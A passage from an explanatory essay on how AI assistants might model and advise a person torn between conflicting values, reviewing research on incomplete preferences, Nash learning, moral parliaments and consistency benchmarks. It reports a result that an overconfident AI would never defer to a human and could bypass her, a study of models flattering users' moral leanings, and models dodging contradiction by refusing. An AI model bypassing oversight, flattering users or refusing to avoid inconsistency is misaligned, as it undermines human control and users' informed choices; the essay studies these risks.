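| Resign | 1 | 9 | No | Yes |

An AI can safely rule out part-time nights, but it can't rank nights, days and resigning. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two rules for choosing from such a list. One keeps every option that no other option beats, so all three survive. The other keeps only options that come top on at least one function, which rules out the move to days. That seems a bad rule for Ruth, because moving to days would win on a weighted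 average of the two scores whenever her career got between 29% and 57% of the weight.

Using several functions often leaves the AI without an answer. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem. When the AI has to act, it must still weight the values, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human, and asking about every decision isn't practical on a large scale. The objection is strong against an AI that runs a hospital rota by itself, but weaker against an adviser, which can show Ruth the three surviving options without choosing one.

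An AI that makes repeated choices for her would also need something like Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Otherwise it could swap days for nights and then nights for part-time nights, leaving her worse off than if it had kept days.

One way for an AI to decide is to rank the functions by priority. It compares options on the most important function and looks at the next only if they tie. Ruth's rule that a fall always comes before a play works like this. Benavoli and colleagues recommend such an order for shutdown instructions, which an AI should obey whatever else it could achieve. They admit that strict priorities can work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive anywhere, because every car journey carries some risk of killing someone.

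Keeping several objectives might also improve the AI. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) make this case for measures of fairness and privacy that can't all be satisfied at once. They argue that each measure captures something the others miss, and that training on several together stops a model from exploiting the quirks of one. But some of their evidence comes from image-recognition tasks, and none of it concerns one person's conflicting values.

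### Small improvements and parity

An unranked pair is easy to confuse with a tie, but the free taxi to the play would break a tie and leave an unranked pair unranked. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If Ruth's night and day jobs were exactly equal, raising the day job's career score from 6 to 6.5 would make her prefer days. If she is still torn after the increase, the two jobs weren't equal, although neither was better.

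One weakness in the argument is that Ruth may not know which job is better. A slightly better day job wouldn't remove that doubt, but a week's trial might. Benavoli and colleagues also model people who can't tell two options apart because the options' scores are too close. Such a person might also ignore a small improvement, but a somewhat larger one would settle the choice. With Ruth's two functions, by contrast, the day job wouldn't outrank nights until its career score reached 9. An AI could therefore learn something by asking Ruth how much better the day job would have to be for her to prefer it.

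Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par" and denies that they are incomparable. *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. Yet Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter, whom Chang calls Talentlessi. Chang then imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She thinks one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. A critic can reply that small steps add up, as when someone removes grains from a heap until there is no heap.

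A set of utility functions represents parity and incomparability the same way, by not ranking the options, but the difference could still matter to Ruth. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that a person whose options are on a par can commit to one and so create a reason to choose it. An AI that chose for Ruth would do so without her commitment.

### What forced choices do to the data

Developers who collect comparisons for a reward model usually make people pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes a sensible person look erratic. In their account, someone who has to choose between incomparable options weighs them differently from one occasion to the next.

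After a good shift, for example, Ruth might give her career a weight of 0.6. Nights then score 6.6 and days 6.4, so she picks nights. After a bad shift the weight drops to 0.4, nights score 5.4 and days 6.6, and she picks days. She never picks part-time nights over days, because no weighting favours them. An AI that assumes she has one fixed utility function will treat her reversals as mistakes.

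Forcing a person to choose between options she can't compare can affect whether an AI defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which an AI can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a human who can stop the plan. They prove that if the AI is certain what she wants and also believes that she chooses with random errors, deferring is never its best move, because it can't learn anything from her judgment and she might stop a good plan by accident. Forced choices between conflicting values can look like random errors, so they could give an AI a reason to bypass her. If people could answer "I can't compare these", deferring to a rational person would never be clearly worse than acting alone.

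But the proof depends on the AI's certainty. In 1,000 simulations with a single utility function, an AI that used only its best guess about the human's preferences never deferred, while versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Developers could therefore reduce the danger, even with forced choices, by building AIs that track their uncertainty.

Changing the questionnaire would still improve the record, provided it offered separate answers for "equally good" and "I can't compare them". Otherwise Ruth and her indifferent colleague would again look the same in the record. But several utility functions are harder to learn than one, and an AI that learned them would be undecided more often.

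### Preferences that go in a circle

A reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a model that compares two answers and estimates how likely people are to prefer one to the other. These estimates do not have to form a ranking. The chatbot then learns a Nash equilibrium, which is a mix of answers, each with its own probability, that no other mix beats more than half the time.

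Ruth's choices among posts A, B and C show the difference. In the even cycle, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time. In the uneven one, she picks A over B 90% of the time. Without any penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour, the two methods lead to these recommendations:

| Post | Even cycle, reward model | Even cycle, Nash learning | Uneven cycle, reward model | Uneven cycle, Nash learning |
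|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tied | 33% | Always | 25% |
| B | Tied | 33% | Never | 25% |
| C | Tied | 33% | Never | 50% |

In the uneven cycle, Nash learning recommends C most often because C beats A, which would otherwise be the strongest post. This mix would win exactly half the time against a rival that always recommended the same post, whichever post that was.

Munos and colleagues think such a mix suits a divided population better. In their example, the combined preferences of three equally large groups form a cycle, and Nash learning gives each of three answers a probability of one third. If one group becomes slightly smaller, a chatbot trained on a reward model gives everyone one answer, and if that group becomes slightly larger, it gives everyone another, while the Nash mix barely changes in either case.

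A mix is less useful to Ruth. If she asks about the posts three times, she may get three different recommendations, and whichever one she takes, there is another post she would choose over it at least 70% of the time. A mix isn't ideal for a population either, because a chatbot that names each post a third of the time will often recommend the wrong one to a pharmacist who has a firm favourite.

Cycles may be common when many people's preferences are combined. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if at least three people rank answers partly at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real raters may agree more than this assumes, for instance because they all reject answers with obvious errors.

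Their other main result is a limit on what Nash learning can preserve. The method mixes answers only when no single answer beats every other by a majority, so a minority's view survives only when it is part of a cycle of majority preferences. If 60% of people favour putting Ruth's father first and 40% favour her daughter, and these are the only answers, the chatbot will always say "father".

The method also doesn't distinguish Ruth's ambivalence about resigning from her colleague's indifference, since both produce an even split. Every mix of the two answers is then equally good. Munos and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the chatbot's starting behaviour, and prove that this leaves exactly one equilibrium. In an even split, the penalty makes the chatbot keep its starting behaviour.

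Comparing every pair of answers also takes a lot of computation, since 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this with a "general preference model", which represents each answer as an arrow. In the simplest version, the arrows are like hands on a clock face, and each beats any arrow less than half a turn ahead of it. The chance of choosing one answer over another is

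1 / (1 + e<sup>−sin θ</sup>),

where θ is the angle from the first arrow forward to the second. Put A at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8. Each arrow is then a third of a turn behind the one it beats, and the formula gives a 70% chance in all three comparisons, which is exactly Ruth's even cycle.

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from an existing dataset. Their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. This shows that their method can represent cyclic preferences, but not that people often have them. On a standard test of reward models, the method raised a small model's score from 74.9% to 82.3%, but a larger model's only from 90.6% to 91.9%.

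The clock face can't represent an option that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose the hospital also offers post D, which Ruth prefers to A, B and C. D's arrow would need the other three to be less than half a turn ahead, which is impossible because they are spread around the whole face. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that adding dimensions solves this for some cycles, but that any fixed number of dimensions fails for at least one cycle. They therefore give each option an ordinary score as well as an arrow. If D's score is 2 points higher than the others', D beats each of them at least 73% of the time, wherever its arrow points, and A, B and C still form a cycle. The combination improved results on a newer test only slightly, by 1.23 percentage points in one example.

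Other researchers are extending these methods. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which many image generators use, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the arrows. But a model that can learn any pattern can also learn bad ones. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists reinforcing raters' biases as a risk. If people reverse a moral judgment because of a questionnaire's layout, the model may learn that reversal as faithfully as it learns a considered view.

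### A parliament of parts

An AI could also treat Ruth's career and family as two parties and look for a fair deal between them. The simplest method is to add up the parties' weighted scores. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that seems to make this method unavoidable. If an AI meets the usual conditions for ranking gambles, and prefers one option to another whenever everyone it serves does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, which replaces Ruth's two functions with one.

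A weighted sum also depends on how the AI scales the scores. With weights of 0.6 for Ruth's family and 0.4 for her career, moving to day shifts beats staying on nights by 6.6 to 5.4. If the AI had scored her career out of 30 instead of 10, nights would win by 12.6 to 11.4, even though her preferences were the same.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a method that can avoid this problem. It was designed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates may trade votes, suggest new options and agree on compromises before they vote. Newberry and Ord favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning.

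Their example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and divides the rest among three theories that forbid it. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would eat the pie despite being 60% confident that eating it was wrong. In the parliament, the human-welfare delegates would lose little if she ate something else, so they could give up their votes on dinner in return for support on something they care about more.

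Chance voting encourages such deals. Suppose family has 60% of the delegates in Ruth's parliament and career has 40%. Under majority rule, the family delegates have no reason to bargain because they have enough votes to choose resigning. With chance voting, resigning has a 60% chance and nights a 40% chance unless the delegates agree on something else.

| | Average career score | Average family score |
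|---|---|---|
| Lottery between resigning and nights | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Agreement to move to days | 6 | 7 |

Both parties do better by agreeing on days. Neither has to compare career points with family points, so changing the scale makes no difference.

Of these methods, the parliament comes closest to what people do when they use their ambivalence constructively, because it looks for an option that both sides can accept. It could also handle part of what Ruth owes after breaking a promise. Her daughter's delegates might agree to a visit to the father on Thursday only if Ruth promised to make amends on Friday. But the AI does the searching, so if ambivalence helps Ruth by making her take in more information, or by encouraging a negotiating partner to speak up, a debate simulated inside her assistant won't provide that benefit.

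Somebody also has to allocate the seats. Newberry and Ord allocate them by a person's confidence in each theory, but Ruth has no doubt that she cares about both her work and her family. The allocation matters because if family had more than two thirds of the seats, its delegates would rather risk the lottery than agree to days. If the delegates can't agree, chance decides whether Ruth resigns. Newberry and Ord regard the parliament as a set of possible methods, and note that every voting system has at least one important theoretical defect.

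### When the better forecaster gains influence

Harsanyi's weighted sum has a problem when the parties disagree about what will happen. Influence then shifts to the better forecaster, as Kulveit and Hadshar warned. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the exact rule for this shift. If no alternative to the machine's policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, judged by each party's own beliefs, the machine must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine later observes.

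Suppose an anxious part of Ruth thinks her father has a 30% chance of falling on any given evening, while a calm part thinks the chance is 10%. The two parts start with equal influence over her assistant.

| What the assistant observes | Anxious part's influence | Calm part's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One fall on the first evening | 75% | 25% |
| Falls on the first two evenings | 90% | 10% |
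| Seven evenings without a fall | 15% | 85% |

Both parts have a reason to accept this in advance. Each thinks its own forecast is better, so each expects to hold 53% of the influence on average after the first evening. The arrangement is like a bet with control of the assistant as the stake. If the parts had the same beliefs, their weights would never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives Harsanyi's fixed weights as this special case.

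This is a strange way to treat parts of one person. If the calm part represents Ruth's work and her daughter's play, those concerns would still be on record after two falls but would hardly affect what the assistant did.

Critch's assumptions fit two countries or companies better than two moods. The parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Ruth's anxious and calm parts share one memory and could learn from the same falls. An assistant could instead use its own forecast for both parts and keep their weights fixed. That would protect the calm part's concerns, but each part would give up a bet it expected to win.

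The theorem also doesn't set the starting weights, which Critch leaves to negotiation between the parties. Ruth's parts can't negotiate with a developer, so unless the assistant asks Ruth, the developer's default settings will determine how much weight her work gets relative to her family.

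## How should an AI treat a person who is in conflict?

An assistant has to decide what to say to Ruth and what to do, however it represents her conflict. Suppose a hospital in Toronto offers her a two-year post with day shifts and better pay, and wants an answer by Friday. Her daughter could come with her, but her father couldn't. On Monday he has a bad fall, and Ruth tells her assistant to turn the job down. On Wednesday, after a terrible night shift, she tells it to accept.

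### Four ways to answer

| Assistant | Monday, after the fall | Wednesday, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the last instruction | Sends a refusal | Writes to ask for the job back |
| Computes the answer | Advises her to go | Advises her to go |
| Echoes her mood | Agrees that family comes first, and explains why | Agrees that she has earned a change, and explains why |
| Lays out the conflict | Points out that she has until Friday, and lists what she would gain and lose either way | Reminds her of what she said on Monday, and reports what it has found out since |

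The obedient assistant is usually right to do as it's told. When Ruth asks it to move a dental appointment, she doesn't want to discuss her values. But it treats whatever she said last as settled, and if she changes her mind by Wednesday, the hospital may already have hired someone else. The assistant would do much less damage if it asked her to confirm before sending any letter she couldn't take back.

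The calculating assistant scores Toronto at 9 out of 10 for her career and 3 for her family, and staying at 4 and 8. If her career gets 55% of the weight, Toronto scores higher, by 6.3 to 5.8. If it gets 45%, staying scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.7. Ruth has never said which weight is right, so the assistant must have guessed, perhaps from how long she spent looking at flats in Toronto. That guess made the choice for her, which is the only reason the assistant's advice stays the same all week.

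Ruth might enjoy both conversations with the echoing assistant, but by Friday she would have a strong argument for each side, and her decision would depend on how the night before had gone.

The assistant that lays out the conflict separates what Ruth can find out from what she has to decide. She can find out whether the hospital would let her start in the spring, whether a neighbour could answer her father's calls, and how likely he is to need full-time care within two years. The assistant looks up what it can. If she is still torn when she has the answers, it tells her that more facts may not settle the matter. Once she chooses, it helps her carry out her decision and tell her father.

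### The standards of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend something close to this last approach. They argue that an AI should follow standards that suit its role instead of trying to satisfy a person's preferences. When those preferences are incomplete or keep changing, there may be no fact about which ones the AI should satisfy, but it can still do its job well or badly.

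Their good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person values, or that a preference she showed in one setting holds in another. If her choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best. It lets her values grow but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry person from hurting somebody. For the same reason, it might refuse if Ruth asked it to tell her father that she would only be away for a month.

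Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept calculation for some decisions. People buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against price or time against comfort, and a single score can describe those trades well enough. If Ruth decides on Toronto, her assistant can safely rank the flights.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do some of this. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and don't report what they would want for themselves. The researchers also see a step towards their approach in constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and then trains on the revisions. A developer could similarly ask raters how well an answer serves someone who is torn. But if raters like decisive advice, training on their scores will produce decisive advice, whatever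 the developer has written about the assistant's role.

Someone also has to define the role. If the Toronto hospital provided the assistant to help it recruit, doing the job well might mean getting Ruth to sign. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, and they expect standards to differ between systems. They reject the goal of a single powerful AI that serves humanity's combined preferences. Their alternative requires people to agree on how each system should behave, even if their values don't converge. Ruth's father has a stake in what her assistant says about Toronto, but he probably wouldn't be invited to the negotiations.

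A related proposal, full-stack alignment, would give AI richer descriptions of values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes it as treating values as layers that run from the technical system up through organisations and institutions, and as asking designers to record the norms, roles and obligations behind them. An assistant with such a record would know that Ruth had promised to come whenever her father called, and could therefore see that she would owe him something if she left. From a score, it would know only that she preferred staying by some margin. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal is largely descriptive, because it specifies what the layers should look like but not how to train a system to respect them.

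### Limits on changing a person

What the assistant says to Ruth may also change how she feels about Toronto by Friday. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, so designers should govern this influence rather than try to eliminate it. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values. In their model, the AI's actions and the design of its interface affect these preferences, as well as the person's beliefs and circumstances. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change them.

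One of these limits, which they call inner coherence, caps the conflict between layers:

D<sub>0</sub> + γD<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>D<sub>2</sub> + … ≤ ε

D is the disagreement between the layers at each moment, γ is a number up to 1, with lower values making later conflict count for less, and ε is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure disagreement, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two layers, it ranges from 0, when they would make the same choices equally often, to 1, when they would never make the same choice.

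Suppose Ruth would choose Toronto 90% of the time if she followed her short-term wants, and 10% of the time if she followed her sense of herself as a daughter. The divergence is 0.53. Suppose also that the job stays open for 30 days, every day counts equally, and designers have set the limit at 5.

| What the assistant does | Daily conflict | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her conflict alone | 0.53 throughout | 15.9 | No |
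| Weakens her sense of duty after a week, so that it would choose Toronto 80% of the time | 0.53 for 7 days, then 0.01 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Weakens her wish to go after a week, so that it would choose Toronto 20% of the time | 0.53 for 7 days, then 0.01 | 4.0 | Yes |

The assistant that left Ruth alone would break the rule because of a conflict it didn't cause, while one that talked her out of either attachment would comply. Kanwal and Tran describe ε as the amount of conflict that the system may *induce*, but their formula adds up all conflict, including what the person would have had anyway. Subtracting that part would fit their purpose better.

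Their own example is a better case for coherence. A person works to support a family, then works so much that the family suffers. The person was earning money for the family's sake, so changing the plan serves what they value. If Ruth wanted the Toronto salary only to pay for her father's care, an assistant could usefully ask who would look after him while she earned it. But if she wants the work for its own sake, neither side of her conflict is a means to the other, so the conflict can't be resolved this way.

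A second limit, reflective endorsement, judges what happened by the preferences the person ends up with. It would count against an assistant that rushed Ruth into a choice she came to regret, but not against one that persuaded her to stop caring about her duty to her father, because by then she wouldn't mind. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs, and those would have to prevent the second case. Their model is a sketch, and they haven't tested it on people.

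Kanwal and Tran discuss a stricter rule by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI acts only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences involved. Ruth would approve of very different advice when she is settled in Toronto than when she is at home with her father, so under this rule the assistant would probably give her none. Kanwal and Tran reject the rule as too conservative.

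### When may an AI change its answer?

Stenseke and colleagues would let a model be morally inconsistent if it has recognisable reasons and is open about them. These conditions distinguish good changes of advice from bad ones fairly well. If Ruth mentions on Wednesday that her aunt is moving in with her father, the assistant can favour Toronto more and say why. If the only change is that she sounds tired, it could not justify changing its advice.

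Stenseke and colleagues also think that benchmarks do harm when they treat moral consistency as always good. Their criticism applies to the test by Nokhiz and colleagues, which counted the same divided judgment, worded in two ways, as a contradiction. Stenseke and colleagues sketch a benchmark that would allow legitimate inconsistency, and favour approaches that look at how a model reaches its answer.

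*VAL-Bench* (2025), which measures whether models express the same beliefs across paired prompts, shows another problem with such scores. Claude models scored almost four times as high as GPT models, but much of the variation between models came from how they refused to answer. A model can avoid contradicting itself by refusing to discuss Toronto, but that doesn't help Ruth.

Itamar Pres co-wrote both the defence of inconsistency and the case for consistency. In the latter, *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures persist because developers train and grade models one answer at a time. The echoing assistant is a good example. Each of its replies to Ruth is reasonable by itself, so the fault appears only when someone compares them.

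Pres, Li and colleagues would therefore score groups of answers together. A developer writes a rule for how a model's answers to related questions should compare, and the model scores 0 when it follows the rule and −1 when it breaks it. To reduce flattery, for example, the rule could require equivalent answers to two prompts that differ only in what the user seems to want to hear. Developers can add this score to the usual training objective, so that the model is still rewarded for being helpful. Otherwise it might learn to avoid contradictions by saying very little.

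The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Pres, Li and colleagues don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they would let answers vary with values that users have openly stated. Two users with the same profile should get answers with the same substance. Users with different profiles should get answers that fit their own principles, and the model shouldn't impose one group's principles on the other.

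The scoring rule works less well for a person whose own values conflict. An assistant that echoes Ruth breaks the rule if she has a single profile all week, but the same replies comply perfectly if she has one profile on Monday and another on Wednesday. The developer has to decide, without help from the rule, whether she has changed her mind or is just exhausted.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2026) raises the same problem about the human feedback that developers use in training. People's moral preferences change over time. Ideally, an AI would follow the legitimate changes and ignore those that come from inattention or bias. A developer with an old set of ratings may be unable to tell them apart, but Ruth's assistant can ask her again after she has slept.

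### Does flexibility become flattery?

An assistant that adapts to Ruth could easily start telling her what she wants to hear. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke et al., 2026) tested this in 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The conversations covered 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. A simulated user described the dilemma, gave one reason for acting and one against, and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four models tested, rated all the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

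| What the researchers varied | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather | No real change |
| A relevant new fact, in everyday dilemmas | Average shifts of up to 0.66 points |
| The user's own view | Average shifts of 0.04 to 0.13 points towards it in three models, and no significant shift in Claude |
| The order of the two reasons | Advice changed sides in 13–22% of cases |
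| Whether the reasons came in one message or two | Advice changed sides in 10–24% of cases |

The average effect of the user's view was small, at most 6.5% of the scale, though in single cases the advice moved by as much as 1.5 points. After users gave their view, the models also used more language that justified it, such as reassurance that would let the user act with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. It is harder to notice than plain agreement, because Ruth would see a careful argument for going to Toronto and have no way of knowing that she would have got an equally careful one for staying if she had favored that.

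Tennant and colleagues treat the user's view as morally irrelevant. That is reasonable for one of their dilemmas, where a resort guest wonders whether to expose the resort's unethical practices, since wanting to keep quiet doesn't make silence right. It is less reasonable for Ruth, because how much she wants to go partly determines whether going is a good choice. In a case like hers, an adviser could properly give her leaning some weight, but it should still tell her about the same risks to her father whichever way she leans.

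The experiment also suggests a risk for assistants that try not to take sides. The researchers scripted the model's first reply to ask what the user thought they should do, and most of the models then shifted towards the user's answer. A tactful adviser might well ask the same question. An assistant could reduce the risk by setting out the considerations before it asks Ruth which way she is leaning.

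The order of the reasons may matter even more. When the two reasons came in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one. Ruth is likely to end with whatever has just upset her, which is her father's fall on Monday and the night shift on Wednesday. A model with this bias could echo her moods even if her opinion had no effect on it.

Tennant and colleagues measured whether a model's advice changed, not whether it was good, so a model that always replied "it depends" would pass every test except the one with relevant new facts. Their dilemmas come from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which does assess quality, by evaluating a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. But as Tennant and colleagues point out, a model can reason impressively towards whichever conclusion the user prefers, so developers need both kinds of test.

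Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined the MoReBench data in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* and concluded that models are significantly more capable at moral reasoning than people had believed. Better reasoning won't necessarily stop a model from flattering a person in conflict, though, because it can also make the flattery more convincing.

A balanced description of a dilemma can still lead to a one-sided answer. Harvard's Ash Center reports a study in which models recognised the structure of moral dilemmas but resolved them in ways that didn't fit their own descriptions. The researchers worry that a model that only appears to grapple with a dilemma may be "earning users' trust under false pretenses." Ruth's assistant could list her reasons fairly and still steer her in its last sentence.

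### People who want the conflict to end

Ruth may be desperate for help, and an assistant that only lists the considerations on each side may not feel very helpful. Staying neutral also affects the outcome. She loses the job if she hasn't replied by Friday, so every day she spends undecided favours staying where she is. The assistant should at least tell her that.

An AI can often do more, because other people's inconsistencies are easier to see than one's own. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people in the UK, in which people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. Suppose Ruth once told her brother that he had every right to work abroad while their father was ill. An assistant that remembered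 this could ask why the same doesn't apply to her. She might have a good answer, perhaps that her brother never promised to come when their father called. If she doesn't, some of her guilt may go away. Either way, she gets an outsider's view and still makes the decision herself.

Such questions can also do harm, because they favour whatever is easiest to put into words. The essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, from Minding Our Way, calls one version of this "false consistency". In its example, Alice presses Bob to help with her homework. Bob doesn't want to but can't quite say why, so he decides that the feeling doesn't count. The essay suggests, as a guess, that people who silence their feelings like this build up resentment.

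Ruth could easily list the advantages of Toronto, such as the pay and the day shifts, but she might only be able to say about her father that she can't bear to go. An assistant that asked her to justify everything would tilt her towards Toronto without recommending it. It would do better to list the feeling in her own words.

If Ruth asks outright what she should do, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant stay agnostic. That seems too strict, since many people would expect a friend to answer. But an assistant influences far more people than a friend does. If a popular one leaned slightly towards careers, it would push everyone with an ailing parent and a job offer in the same direction. The assistant could instead give a conditional answer, telling Ruth to stay if she would regret missing these two years with her father more than she would regret losing the post. Or it could give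 an opinion, provided it told her how little the opinion was based on and which considerations would reverse it.

Some people need help sticking to a decision more than they need advice. Kanwal and Tran suggest that AI systems could help people keep commitments as well as deliberate. On Friday Ruth might decide to stay, and tell her assistant not to let her reopen the question until the spring. At four o'clock on Sunday morning, after another terrible shift, she might ask it to write to Toronto again. An assistant that always obeyed her last instruction would send the letter, while one that held her rigidly to Friday's rule might stop her from acting on a real change of mind. The assistant could instead draft the letter, remind her of Friday's request, and offer to send the letter once she had slept.
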